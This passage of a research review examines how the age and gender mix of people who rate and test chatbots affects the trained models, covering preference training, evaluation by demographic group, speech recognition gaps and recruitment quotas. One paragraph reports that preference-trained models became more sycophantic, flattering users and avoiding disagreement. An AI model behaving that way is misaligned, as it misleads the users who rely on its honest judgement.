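Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, took the next step and trained models on these ratings. Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings
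- a version that also learned each person's individual preferences
- a version of Llama with no further training, which received a description of the participant in its instructions

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the model trained on everyone's preferences 4.3 points higher than the generic model, and the version tailored to each person 5.8 points higher. Individual tailoring therefore added only about 1.5 points, and tailoring a model to all women or all people over 55 might add even less. But the people who talked to models in the original study had supplied an average of only about 49 ratings each, so more data per person might reveal larger differences.

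The result doesn't show that the diversity of the PRISM participants helped, because nobody trained a comparison model on only the men or only the young people. A narrower group might have taught the model much the same things. The model learned partly to write longer replies, and the advantage of training on everyone's ratings shrank considerably after the researchers adjusted for length. The two trained models were also more sycophantic, flattering users and avoiding disagreement with them. People of many ages and backgrounds may like these traits, and balancing the raters wouldn't change that.

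Giving the model a description of the user lowered its ratings. For participants whose description contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment status, the replies received an average rating of 52, compared with 65 for the individually trained model. Most of the difference seems to come from shorter replies. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a chatbot can make up for skewed training if it knows the user's age and gender.

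All the participants in the follow-up had contributed to the training data. *PEBS* (2026) includes a test on people who hadn't. Its reward model learned from 1,113 PRISM participants, then predicted which replies another 278 people had preferred. It was right for 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence that such predictions carry over to new people to some extent. It doesn't show how well they carry over between genders or age groups, because the training and test groups had a similar mix of people.

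### A panel that matches the population

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) came closest to an experiment on skew itself in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They trained Llama models on ratings from different sets of PRISM participants. One model learned from all 1,394 people with usable ratings, and another from a panel of 145 chosen to match American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.

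The test used 75 principles for AI behaviour that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the panel's feedback beat the one trained on everybody's feedback in 61.8% of comparisons, despite having a tenth as much data. It also beat a model trained on feedback from 230 people in PRISM's representative American sample in 57.6% of comparisons.

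It is hard to know how much of the panel model's lead comes from matching the population. All the models were trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through each of its examples about 20 times, while the model trained on everybody's feedback went through each only twice. When Sana and colleagues repeated the comparison between the panel's model and the American sample's model with less training, the panel's model still led, by a slightly smaller margin. Its training also weighted every person equally, whereas the training on everybody's feedback gave more weight to people who had supplied more comparisons.

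None of the five models in the test was trained on 145 people chosen at random, which would have been the most useful comparison. Without it, the panel's success could be due to its demographic balance, the equal weighting or the particular people on it. The panel also matched seven characteristics at once, so the result can't be attributed to age or gender. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were recruited in the United States.

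GPT-5.2, rather than any Americans, judged which of the finished models' answers followed the principles. Its rankings were fairly consistent when it ranked the same answers again. That makes them more reliable, but doesn't show that older people or women would have ranked the answers the same way.

### Preferences that language models wrote

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human contributors. For *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün created 5,000 synthetic "villagers" with ages, genders, incomes, education and personalities based largely on American statistics. All the preferences came from a language model, which received each villager's profile and ten everyday problems, such as losing a job or having no friends, and wrote one response the villager would agree with and one the villager would reject.

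The researchers used DPO to train a Llama model on the resulting 50,000 pairs. A language model then scored how closely the replies before and after training matched each villager's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement was 0.075 lower for social problems than for money and work problems. More educated villagers gained more, but the main estimate implies a tiny gap of about 0.006 between the lowest and highest of nine education levels. With 50,000 observations, even a gap that small can be statistically significant.

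Age didn't predict who benefited in the main analysis (p = 0.16). In a second analysis that also accounted for personality, older villagers gained very slightly less. Berber and Oğuztüzün gave every villager a gender but didn't include it in their analysis, so the study has no result on whether women or men gained more.

The paper argues that social problems suffered a double disadvantage because villagers found them more distressing to begin with. However, its table shows lower distress ratings for social problems than for money and work problems. The difference in improvement remains, but there is much less support for the argument that training worsened an existing disadvantage.

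More importantly, the results depend on a language model's simulation of what people prefer. If it wrote much the same preferences for a villager of 25 and one of 70, training would appear to benefit both equally, even if real people of those ages want different things. A model can also exaggerate the differences between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares people's ratings with those of models told to rate as a member of some group. Women's ratings of offensiveness differed from the overall average by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. But models trained to follow instructions shifted their ratings when told to answer as a woman, apparently because they relied on stereotypes.

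In the follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues compared synthetic preferences with real ones by having GPT-4o play each returning participant, using that person's demographic details and self-description. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in nearly the same order as the real ones. But when they read a real participant's conversations and guessed that person's favourite model, they were right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings agreed with their choice of favourite 69% of the time. Synthetic participants may therefore be good enough to find the most popular model, but they are a poor substitute for real participants when identifying the people it fails.

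## Testing a finished model across age and gender groups

To find out which groups a model serves badly, a developer has to test it with members of each group and report their scores separately. Worst-group performance is the lowest of these scores. If a chatbot completes 80% of younger people's tasks and 60% of older people's, its worst-group performance is 60%. Changing the mix of ages in the test would change the average score but not the worst-group performance.

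A test may measure at least three different things:

- Task success is whether the person got the job done, such as booking the right appointment.
- Satisfaction is how good the person thought the conversation was, usually on a rating scale.
- Preference between models is which of two models the person liked more.

These can give different answers. Someone may be very satisfied with a confident but wrong answer about a medicine. Or suppose older people rate two models 40 and 50 out of 100, while younger people rate the same models 80 and 90. Both groups prefer the second model, so a preference test finds no disagreement, even though older people are much less satisfied with both. (They could also just be stricter raters, which is a problem for satisfaction scores in general.)

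### Preferences by age in HUMAINE

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 language models in a test called HUMAINE. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked the better model or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

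The researchers recruited people in 22 strata, or separately sampled groups. In each country there were three age bands and four ethnic groups, plus three political groups in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. One person could belong to several strata, so a statistical model had to work out whether a young Hispanic Democrat's choices reflected age, ethnicity or politics. It gives model A an advantage over model B of

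η = (difference in overall skill) + (1/√3) × (difference in adjustments for the person's age, ethnicity and politics)

and turns this into the probability that the person chooses A:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 0.2, two equally good models tie 9% of the time, and an advantage of 0.5 wins A 67% of comparisons. The model is hierarchical, which means that it estimates all the groups' adjustments together and pulls the uncertain ones towards zero. For the overall ranking, the researchers weighted the adjustments to match census data.

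Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked 1st in the United States and 2nd in the United Kingdom among people aged 18 to 34, but 5th and 10th among people aged 55 and over.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in score could move one of them several places. But this is also true of the rankings by ethnicity and politics, and the strata were similar in size, so it doesn't easily explain why age mattered more.

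Disagreement over rankings doesn't show that a model fails a group. The model in 10th place among older British people may still be one they would happily use. A language model classified 92.6% of all conversations as having achieved the user's goal, based on the transcripts, but Petrova and colleagues don't break this down by age. They interpret a rise in ties, from 9.7% of comparisons among the youngest people to 12.5% among the oldest, as indecision, but older people might equally have found both models good or both bad.

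Gender was not one of the strata, so HUMAINE provides no evidence on whether men and women rank models differently. Its statistical model assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's ethnicity or politics. HUMAINE checked this assumption on tie rates. Effects specific to particular combinations of age and politics explained 7% of the variation in the United States but 35% in the United Kingdom, where some groups were small.

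All three authors work for the recruitment site Prolific, which would benefit if developers decided they needed demographically balanced samples. This isn't a reason to dismiss the result, especially since anyone can reanalyse the public data.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing models so that the lowest win rate in any user group is as high as possible. The method can give a probability to each of several models instead of picking a single winner. On votes from LMArena, a public website for comparing models, the standard version chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version, which protects the worst-off group, spread its choice over four models and raised the lowest win rate among groups of users who wrote in different languages.

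A developer sets the level of protection as a total variation distance between the mix of groups in the votes and the mix in the population, so 0.2 guards against a fifth of the votes having come from the wrong groups. With HUMAINE's data, more protection raised win rates for the worst-off groups and modestly lowered them for the best-off. However, Khalaf and colleagues grouped people by ethnicity, not age. Random assignment also means that an older person may still get a model that older people dislike.

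### Task success by age and dialect

Seshadri and colleagues counted a task with their customer-service agent as successful only if the shop's database ended up in exactly the right state and the agent had given all the required information. Each person attempted four of 18 tasks.

Each group in the table had about 40 Americans, except the group of the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which had 22.

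| Age | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

These results show why intersections of groups matter. The agent completed only a third of tasks for older AAVE speakers, but age appears to make no difference when people are pooled across dialects, because success is about 45% in both the youngest and the oldest groups. The study doesn't break results down by gender, so there could also be a gap between older women and older men that these figures don't show.

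The fall with age among AAVE speakers is much less certain than the gap between dialects. A rough 95% interval for the change between the youngest and oldest groups, which treats every dialogue as independent, runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 20. The gap between dialects among people aged 55 and over is 19 points and statistically significant (p = 0.001). It is also uncertain whether this gap grows with age. The gap was 8 points among the youngest people, and a rough interval for the growth runs from −6 to 27 points. Seshadri and colleagues say that the gap grows significantly, but they fitted a separate statistical model to each age group, which tests for a gap at each age and not for growth.

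The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real people and attributed 62.2% of the failures to the customer alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. A gap in success may therefore partly reflect how well people followed the instructions for an artificial task. The gap still matters because a better agent would notice more of its customers' mistakes. With the oldest AAVE speakers, the agent took the right kind of action but got the details wrong in 45.8% of tasks, compared with 23.2% for Standard American English speakers of the same age.

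### What simulated users would have predicted

Testing with simulated users is far cheaper than recruiting people, so it is worth knowing how well their results match those of each group. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They then calculated

calibration error = Σ w × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|

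where w is the share of the human dialogues at each level. Taking absolute values stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. For Americans, the two mismatches reported earlier, on tasks with simulated success rates of 0% and 60%, nearly cancel out in the plain averages (30% in simulation and 35% with people). The calibration error for these two levels is 25.9 points.

Across all six levels, the error was 11 to 15 points for each age group of Standard American English speakers and 18 to 22 points for each age group of AAVE speakers. It did not steadily rise or fall with age in either dialect. Small samples inflate this measure because chance differences in either direction count as errors. With about 27 dialogues at each level, even a perfect simulation would have an error of roughly 5 points. Five runs per task is also very few, since an agent that completes a task 20% of the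 time has a one in three chance of failing all five. But neither problem easily explains why the error was so much larger for AAVE speakers.

A low calibration error means only that the simulation predicts a group's results well, and those results may be poor. Developers probably make the opposite mistake more often, assuming that a good score with simulated users holds for everyone.

The choice of simulated user also affects the results. Across all 115 of the benchmark's shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 points for Standard American English speakers, so a change that makes a simulation more realistic for one group can make it less realistic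 for another. Simulated users still seem useful for finding faults cheaply, but a developer needs at least some conversations with real older people to know how well a model works for them.

### How many dialogues a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model succeeds equally often with younger and older people. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the standard formula for the number of observations needed in each group:

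n = 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect and σ² is the variance of the outcome. The two z values depend on how sure the developer wants to be. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, which means that the test detects a real gap of size δ four times out of five, z_β is 0.84. If the success rate is around 50%, σ² is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so detecting a 5-point gap takes

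n = 2 × 2.80² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 dialogues per group.

In most of the groups that Seshadri and colleagues tested, forty people attempted four tasks each, producing 160 dialogues per group. With that many, the smallest gap the developer could detect with the same power is about 16 points. Many gaps that matter to users are smaller, so a test of this size can easily miss them.

The calculation also assumes that the dialogues are independent, which isn't true if the same person supplies several. Someone who writes confusing requests will probably do so every time. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, four dialogues per person inflate the variance by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The 160 dialogues are equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the smallest detectable gap rises to about 20 points. Herron and colleagues therefore recommend averaging each person's results and treating people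 as the unit of analysis. Extra dialogues from the same person help only up to a point, because they can't average out the differences between people.

Testing how age and gender interact takes many more dialogues than testing either one alone. A developer needs about 3,140 independent dialogues in total to detect a 5-point gap between younger and older people, and four times as many, or about 12,560, to detect whether the age gap is 5 points larger for women than for men.

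Another problem with reporting the worst of many small groups is that some group will look bad by chance. If a model succeeds half the time with each of eight groups, and the developer tests each group with 160 dialogues, the lowest score will average about 44%. A developer who finds a badly served group this way should test that group again with new people before concluding that the gap is real.

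### Recent tests of speech models

People who speak to a chatbot depend on its speech recognition, which researchers test by age and gender more often than they test conversation. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine speech recognisers on two collections of English recordings. On Common Voice, which volunteers recorded, word error rates for men and women differed by at most 12%. On Fair-Speech, a set of commands for voice assistants, men's error rates were between 1.3 and 2.4 times women's. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger on Fair-Speech because everyone says the same sentences, which would expose differences between voices that varied sentences hide.

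Herron and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation. The men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than the women to be Black, and recognisers consistently make more errors with Black speakers. When they compared people who differed in gender but had the same age band, ethnicity, first language and economic background, the overall gender gap disappeared, and so did the age gap. The matched groups were small and varied a lot, so modest gaps could remain, but the raw figures are not a fair measure of the effect of gender.

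The age results depend on the recogniser too. In Fair-Speech, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with the medium version of Whisper (11.8%) and the lowest with Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). A developer can't assume that a group with a high error rate on one system will also have a high error rate on another.

It also matters whether one reports a ratio or the scores themselves, because a ratio can make a less accurate model look fairer. On Fair-Speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B got 6.8% of men's words wrong and 3.1% of women's, a ratio of 2.2. Wav2Vec2, an older recogniser, had a lower ratio of 1.4, but it made far more errors for both groups, getting 37.9% of men's words wrong and 27.5% of women's.

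Fair-Speech includes nobody over 65. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected ten hours of older adults' English from online videos for *GigaSpeechBench*, and the best recogniser they tested got 13.5% of the words wrong. They have no matching recordings of younger adults, so it is unclear how much of this error comes from age rather than noisy recordings. Error rates also vary among older people. In *WildElder* (2025), a collection of older people's Chinese speech, a recogniser got about 10.4% of characters wrong for women and 16.9% for men, and did markedly worse with people over 85.

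Some results are inconclusive. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports no consistent gender gap in systems that transcribe individual speech sounds. Its age results vary between datasets, and in one dataset the age group with the highest error had only five speakers.

Newer models take speech directly and can hold a conversation, so they have to judge when to start talking. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) tested this skill. The best system's scores differed by 0.05 between age groups and 0.02 between men and women, while human conversation scored between 0.84 and 0.87 in every group.

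Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight models that take speech as input and reply in text. Most transcribed speech and answered questions with about the same accuracy across age and gender groups. But the age comparison used synthetic voices, which the models transcribed with at least 97% accuracy. Real older people's speech is probably harder to transcribe, so this test could easily miss an age gap.

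A model that is equally accurate across groups may still treat them differently. Ambilduke and colleagues had models choose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of a speaker's words. The models chose the stereotyped one about 20 percentage points more often when the instructions stated that the speaker was elderly than when they were given only the voice. Several models had been bad at recognising elderly speakers by voice, which may have protected those speakers from stereotyping.

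### Testing whether skew caused a gap

A finished model may perform worse for one group for reasons other than skew among its contributors. Older people may ask harder questions, the pretraining text may include little about their concerns, or the older people in the test may differ from the younger ones in income or education. Two models may also differ in both design and training data, and Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of each.

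Equal scores across groups are just as inconclusive. If older people happened to ask easier questions, the model could score as well with them as with younger people, even though training on a more balanced dataset would have improved its answers to older people's questions.

In a controlled test, a developer would train several models that differ only in who contributed the training dialogues. The developer could recruit 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people and have them all write and rate dialogues under the same instructions. The developer would then build datasets of equal size, each from 500 of these people, with older people supplying 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the dialogues. After fine-tuning the same pretrained model on each dataset with identical settings, the developer would have new people from both age groups talk to the models without knowing which is which.

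In an invented example, a model trained with 10% of its dialogues from older people succeeds with 60% of older users and 72% of younger users. When older people contribute 50% of the dialogues, it succeeds with 67% and 71%. Changing the mix narrowed the gap from 12 points to 4, and the remaining 4 points need some other explanation. If the success rates had stayed at 60% and 72% whatever the mix, the contributors' ages would not be the cause of the gap.

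The developer also needs to draw several random sets of contributors at each share, because which individuals are chosen can matter more than the mix of groups, as it did in Garnerin and colleagues' audiobook experiments. With five draws at each of the five shares, the developer would have to fine-tune 25 models.

Keeping the size fixed means that every added dialogue from an older person replaces one from a younger person. If results for younger users worsen as the share of older contributors rises, the cause could be the loss of younger people's dialogues. A second series that adds older people's dialogues without removing any would help to settle this. The developer could also change only the raters, to isolate judgement shift, or only the writers, to test for input shift and coverage gaps.

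The testing would probably cost more than the training. Detecting a 5-point difference between two shares takes about 1,570 independent dialogues with older users for each share. Testing all five shares would therefore take about 7,850 dialogues with older users and another 7,850 with younger users.

Garnerin and colleagues, the Edinburgh team, and Ali and colleagues each carried out part of this design, but nobody seems to have combined the parts for a chat model.

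## How much age and gender explain

The case for balancing contributors by age and gender rests on three claims:

- Age or gender groups differ in what they write or in which replies they prefer.
- This difference in the training dialogues changes how the model behaves.
- Age and gender labels capture the difference, so a pool with the right share of each group also has roughly the right mix of requests and preferences.

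If all three are true, balancing should make a model work better for its target population. There is reasonable evidence that groups can differ and that these differences can affect the model. Older and younger people in the Edinburgh recordings talked to the booking system very differently, and Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. Researchers disagree much more about whether age and gender labels capture what matters. Most of their evidence comes from ratings of offensive or unsafe text, so it concerns judgement shift much more than input shift.

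### What demographics add once the rater is known

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what one person will do from the average of that person's group. For example, even if women on average find a comment more toxic than men do, a particular woman may not.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographics help to predict individual ratings. They trained models on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. The basic model had a separate final layer for each rater, trained on about 22 ratings by that person. A second version added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender or age band, and a third assigned people to the shared layers at random. The table gives the models' F1 scores on individual ratings.

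| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The score for the youngest raters rose by about a point, but it rose as much when the groups were shuffled, so the raters' age did not explain the increase.

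This doesn't show that groups rate alike, because the model had already learned each rater's habits, including any that are more common in one group. Similarly, if you know how tall each person is, their sex tells you little more about who can reach a high shelf, even though more men than women can. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that group membership can still help in making a first guess about someone.

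In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later tested such guesses on new people, fine-tuning Llama 3 on five datasets with 2,614 raters in total. The tasks included judging politeness, offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for raters it had seen in training. Giving it an ID number for each rater helped much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference.

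Demographics barely helped the model with people who were not in the training data. The earlier improvement had come mostly from raters with a unique profile, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. The model had apparently used these profiles to identify individual raters.

This is the sceptics' best evidence, because a developer who recruits more older people hopes that these recruits will resemble older users who never contributed. But some of the datasets contained few people to learn from. For example, the safety data had only 104 raters to represent every combination of age, gender, race and education.

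Estimates of how much demographics explain are also low. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much of the disagreement about the same text each characteristic could account for. The most that any one characteristic explained was 1.7% in DICES (chatbot safety), 2.6% in POPQUORN (ratings of Reddit comments) and 6.2% in D3CODE, an international dataset whose characteristics include country. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. This fits the weak agreement that Ali and colleagues found among women and among men.

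### Gender effects that change direction

A strong and general effect of gender on judgements should point the same way in different datasets. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models' ratings of offensive language with people's. The models' ratings were closer to women's in four datasets and to men's in the fifth. The gaps were small. In POPQUORN, for example, GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with women's and 0.58 with men's.

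*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) also found that the direction of the gender effect varied by task. Models agreed more with men on Wikipedia comments and less with men on some other tasks. The estimated probability that a model agreed with a rater was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group.

Both studies found that the ambiguity of the text mattered far more. Alipour and colleagues first used the dataset and a person's gender and ethnicity to predict whether a model would give the same rating as that person. On a measure of fit where 0 means the predictors are no help, this scored 0.015. Adding how much people disagreed about the text, along with several other factors, raised the score to 0.213.

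Much of the effect of ambiguity follows from arithmetic. If 95% of people call a comment offensive, a model can agree with 95% of them, but if people split evenly, it can agree with only half. Brown and colleagues make the same point. Neither study tested age, and both measured agreement between people and models, which is only indirect evidence of how groups of people differ from each other.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found no overall effect of age or gender on people's ratings in POPQUORN and a hate speech dataset, after allowing for some individuals rating everything more harshly. According to TDWI's *Research Warns of AI Bias* (2023), an earlier analysis had found that people aged 60 and over rated comments as more offensive. POPQUORN's 262 raters each supplied about 50 offensiveness ratings, so a few strict older people can look like an age effect if an analysis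 treats every rating as independent. However, Maurer and colleagues used a method that shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss a real but modest difference.

Age did matter in combination with the wording of the text or the rater's politics. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These opposite differences partly cancel out when ratings are averaged by age. A pool with the right share of older people could therefore still misrepresent them if most of its older members were liberals.

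### Evidence that age matters

Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, found demographics more useful. Their model, DiADEM, weights each demographic characteristic by how much it helps predict who will disagree and about what. Race and age had the most influence both in DICES and in VOICED, a dataset on political offence. DiADEM also predicted disagreement better than prompted language models and other neural models. In DICES, the correlation between its predictions and actual disagreement was 0.75.

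The weights rank characteristics against one another, so age could be one of the most influential characteristics in DICES and still account for no more than the 1.7% that Wang and colleagues estimated. The correlation of 0.75 doesn't show how much age explains either, because the text of a conversation also helps to predict whether people will disagree about it.

The sample limits what the result shows about older users. According to *GRASP* (2023), the DICES-350 part of the dataset was designed to have equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, combining four ethnic groups with three generations: Gen Z, Millennials and everyone older. The oldest category therefore combined people in their forties with retirees. With 104 reliable raters, each group had only about nine people, so one or two unusual people could affect the result.

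Other studies suggest demographics can be useful. In HUMAINE, age groups disagreed more about how to rank chat models than ethnic or political groups did. Xu, Derricks and colleagues built a model that sends each text to different subnetworks depending on the rater's demographics (*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*). It did especially well on datasets where raters disagreed a lot. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) found that demographics improved predictions of hate speech ratings more when there was more training data, which may be one reason small datasets give discouraging results.

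### How both sides can be right

A small difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting individuals and still change which reply a model learns to prefer. Suppose that men like reply A, compared with reply B, 0.2 standard deviations more than women do. Within each group, preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the groups are the same size, each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so gender explains

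0.1² / (1 + 0.1²) ≈ 1%

of the variation between individuals. If everyone above the overall average chooses A and everyone below it chooses B, men choose A over B by 54% to 46%, and women choose B over A by the same margin.

This difference helps very little in predicting an individual's choice. Someone who knows only a person's gender will guess the choice correctly 54% of the time instead of 50%. Two people of the same gender make the same choice 50.3% of the time, and two people of different genders 49.7%. On a less evenly divided question, gender may not improve the guess at all. If about 80% of all people choose A, the same difference between the groups means that about 83% of men and 77% of women do, so A is the best guess for both.

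The same difference can matter when training a model. If men supply 89% of the judgements, A wins 53% of comparisons, but with equal numbers of men and women the two replies tie. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither reply, the formula from Slocum and colleagues converts that 53% into a 78% chance that the trained model gives A.

Group differences matter most on ambiguous questions. If 95% of people prefer A, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups means that about 96% of one group and 94% of the other prefer it, so A wins whichever group does the rating. A small group difference can change the winner only when people are already closely divided, so ambiguity and demographics are compatible explanations.

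Wang and colleagues explain the conflicting results in a similar way. They treat a judgement as the sum of what people in general think, a shift that depends on the rater's demographics, and a remainder peculiar to the individual. When a model predicts the average of n people's judgements, its expected squared error is

error in predicting the shared and demographic parts + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of the individual remainder. With one person, the remainder can hide any improvement from demographics. With 100 people, it contributes a hundredth as much.

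Their experiments fit this account. Telling language models a rater's demographics and asking them to reason about these hardly changed their accuracy on individual ratings (58.7% without demographics, 58.8% with), but reduced the squared error for the whole population's average judgement from 0.191 to 0.128.

Some of that improvement may come from producing more varied answers rather than from capturing what the groups think. A model given only the text can't distinguish between raters, so it tends to predict that they all agree. Varying the profile produces a mix of answers, and their average can be closer to the truth even if the model assigns the answers to the wrong people. Testing the models with shuffled profiles, as in the 2023 study of toxicity ratings, would show how much of the gain depends on the real profiles.

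Small studies will often miss differences of this size. By Herron and colleagues' sample-size formula, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations on one question takes about 390 people in each group. Dividing DICES-350's raters in half gives about 52 per group, which is enough to detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more on a single conversation.

### What age and gender may stand in for

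Age and gender may matter mainly because they correlate with other traits, such as experience with chatbots, dialect, interests or a habit of chatting to a machine as if it were a person. If so, an analysis that controls for these traits may find no effect of age. Balancing by age could still help, because recruiting older people would bring in more of whichever traits were underrepresented.

Balancing a pool by age or gender works only if the recruits are typical of their group in the respect that matters. Suppose that 80% of younger people but only 40% of older people have used a chatbot, and that the target population has equal numbers of each, so 60% of it has used one. If a developer recruits online and 80% of the recruits in each age group have used a chatbot, a pool with equal numbers of each group will still be 80% experienced. Adding more older people from the same source won't raise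 the share of beginners.

Gender can also be a poor proxy. In the speech data that Herron and colleagues analysed, matching removed the gender gap. Adding more men or women to that data without regard to ethnicity might not have helped the speakers the systems served worst.

Attitudes can be closer than demographics to the cause of differences in ratings. Maurer and colleagues found, in each half of D3CODE's raters separately, that people who thought it very important to protect the vulnerable gave different ratings from those who did not. However, some attitude questions are too similar to the rating itself to explain much. In another dataset, one of the best predictors of a toxicity rating was whether the rater thought the comment should be removed.

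Age and gender are still worth balancing when a pool is very skewed, because a developer can easily ask about them and compare the answers with census figures, while few such figures exist for how people talk to chatbots. But balance on age and gender is weak evidence that the pool represents its target population, and a developer would learn more by also asking contributors a few questions about their experience with chatbots. Maurer and colleagues also suggest matching raters to the material, for example by having many women from different backgrounds rate comments containing slurs against women.

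### The risk of stereotyping

Balancing a pool requires only that groups differ on average, but changing a model's replies according to the user's age or gender requires a guess about the individual, which will often be wrong. In the example with a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, giving everyone the same reply disappoints 50% of people. Giving men reply A and women reply B still disappoints 46%, and it treats every user as typical of a group. Asking users which kind of advice they want would probably do much better.

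Language models may also be wrong about what is typical. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) gave five models every combination of the available details about a rater and compared the predicted ratings with the real ones. One to three well-chosen details usually gave better predictions than the full set, and which details helped depended on the model and the task. For most of the models, no demographic description improved predictions of offensiveness ratings, and mentioning age or gender often made them worse. When the models had to name the emotion in a description of an event, including the rater's age raised one model's accuracy by 12.9 points, but every demographic description made two other models less accurate.

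Wang and colleagues instructed their models never to infer an opinion from an identity, and had them predict in writing how a group would react. Developers can inspect this reasoning, but the researchers warn that the explanations may repeat stereotypes.

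## Methods for correcting a skewed dataset

The most direct way to correct a skewed dataset is to collect dialogues from the people it lacks. New contributors bring their own questions and judgements, so recruitment can address input shift, judgement shift and coverage gaps at once. But it is slow and expensive, and most other methods are ways to make better use of data a developer already has.

### Recruiting the missing people

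A quota reserves a number of places for each group. For Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between chatbot replies, Meta gave a data-labelling vendor target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). The vendor paid contributors between $28 and $90 an hour. The first wave of data collection, in April and May 2025, fell well short of the targets, so Meta ran a second wave in September and October for the groups still underrepresented.

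The two waves had 3,603 contributors in total, and the group was still skewed. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but the mix who did the work was different. In India, 69% of contributors were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by live video call, and many finished late or not at all. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, partly because contributors had to read instructions in English.

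Meta then used an algorithm to select a subset in each country that came closer to the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. It gave up on balancing education. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for all contributors and the second is for the balanced subset.

| Country | People | Men | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 672 → 350 | 55% → 55% | 12% → 18% |
| France | 505 → 225 | 50% → 49% | 8% → 17% |
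| Italy | 531 → 290 | 56% → 53% | 9% → 16% |
| Brazil | 703 → 575 | 56% → 53% | 8% → 8% |
| India | 1,192 → 775 | 69% → 54% | 4% → 6% |

Every group in these subsets is within 10 percentage points of its target, and every group except people aged 55 and over in France and Italy is within 5. But the selection achieved this by leaving out 1,388 people. In France, the number of people aged 55 and over stayed at about 39, and their share doubled because the selection dropped 280 others.

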